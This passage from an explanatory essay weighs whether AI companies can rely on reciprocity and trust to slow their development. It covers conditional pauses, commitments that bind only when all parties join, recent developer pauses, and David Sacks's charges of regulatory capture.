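Lifland would go further and pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China remained determined to race, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is conditional cooperation between countries, starting with a cooperative move. It carries a risk that repeated laboratory games usually don't, because a country that loses its lead in the first round may not get it back.

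Commitments that take effect only when everyone joins, as in the model by Han and colleagues, would reduce that risk. The companies would still need a lawful way to make such commitments, which is one reason government involvement might strengthen reciprocity instead of replacing it.

### The case that it cannot

Reciprocity requires developers to respond to each other's restraint, but the most substantial acts of restraint in 2026 had other causes. OpenAI paused in July and September after accidents of its own, and Anthropic acted alone. When rivals acted together, they agreed on audits and testing but not on a slower pace. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce concluded from the developers' record that they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and favoured regulating them in advance.

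AI developers may also need more restraint than reciprocity and trust can sustain. Players in the Indiana experiments gave up some of a single round's earnings, and could see after each round whether the others had kept to the plan. A company that slows down for a year may permanently lose its position, to avoid a danger when nobody knows where it lies. If Lifland is right that safety requires many years, and Amodei is right that the US lead is less than a year, US companies cannot solve the problem among themselves, however much they trust one another.

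AI companies that call for restraint also face accusations of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Costly safety rules can burden newcomers more than established companies, and a joint slowdown could spare the leaders expensive competition. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

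Anthropic's delay partly answers that challenge, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to hold itself back first. But the delay was short, and a company might accept a small setback now to win favourable rules later. Sacks was not persuaded, and called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture too, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

A company's motive matters a great deal if restraint rests on trust, because a rival that suspects a trick has no reason to reciprocate. Even sincere leaders may therefore struggle to get rivals to match their restraint. Motive matters less if outsiders can verify what a company does and the same limits apply to everyone. The first real evidence could come in early 2027, when the accord's auditors should be in place and Anthropic plans to resume pretraining. By then its rivals will have had time to adopt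 a waiting period of their own, or to use the six weeks to get ahead.
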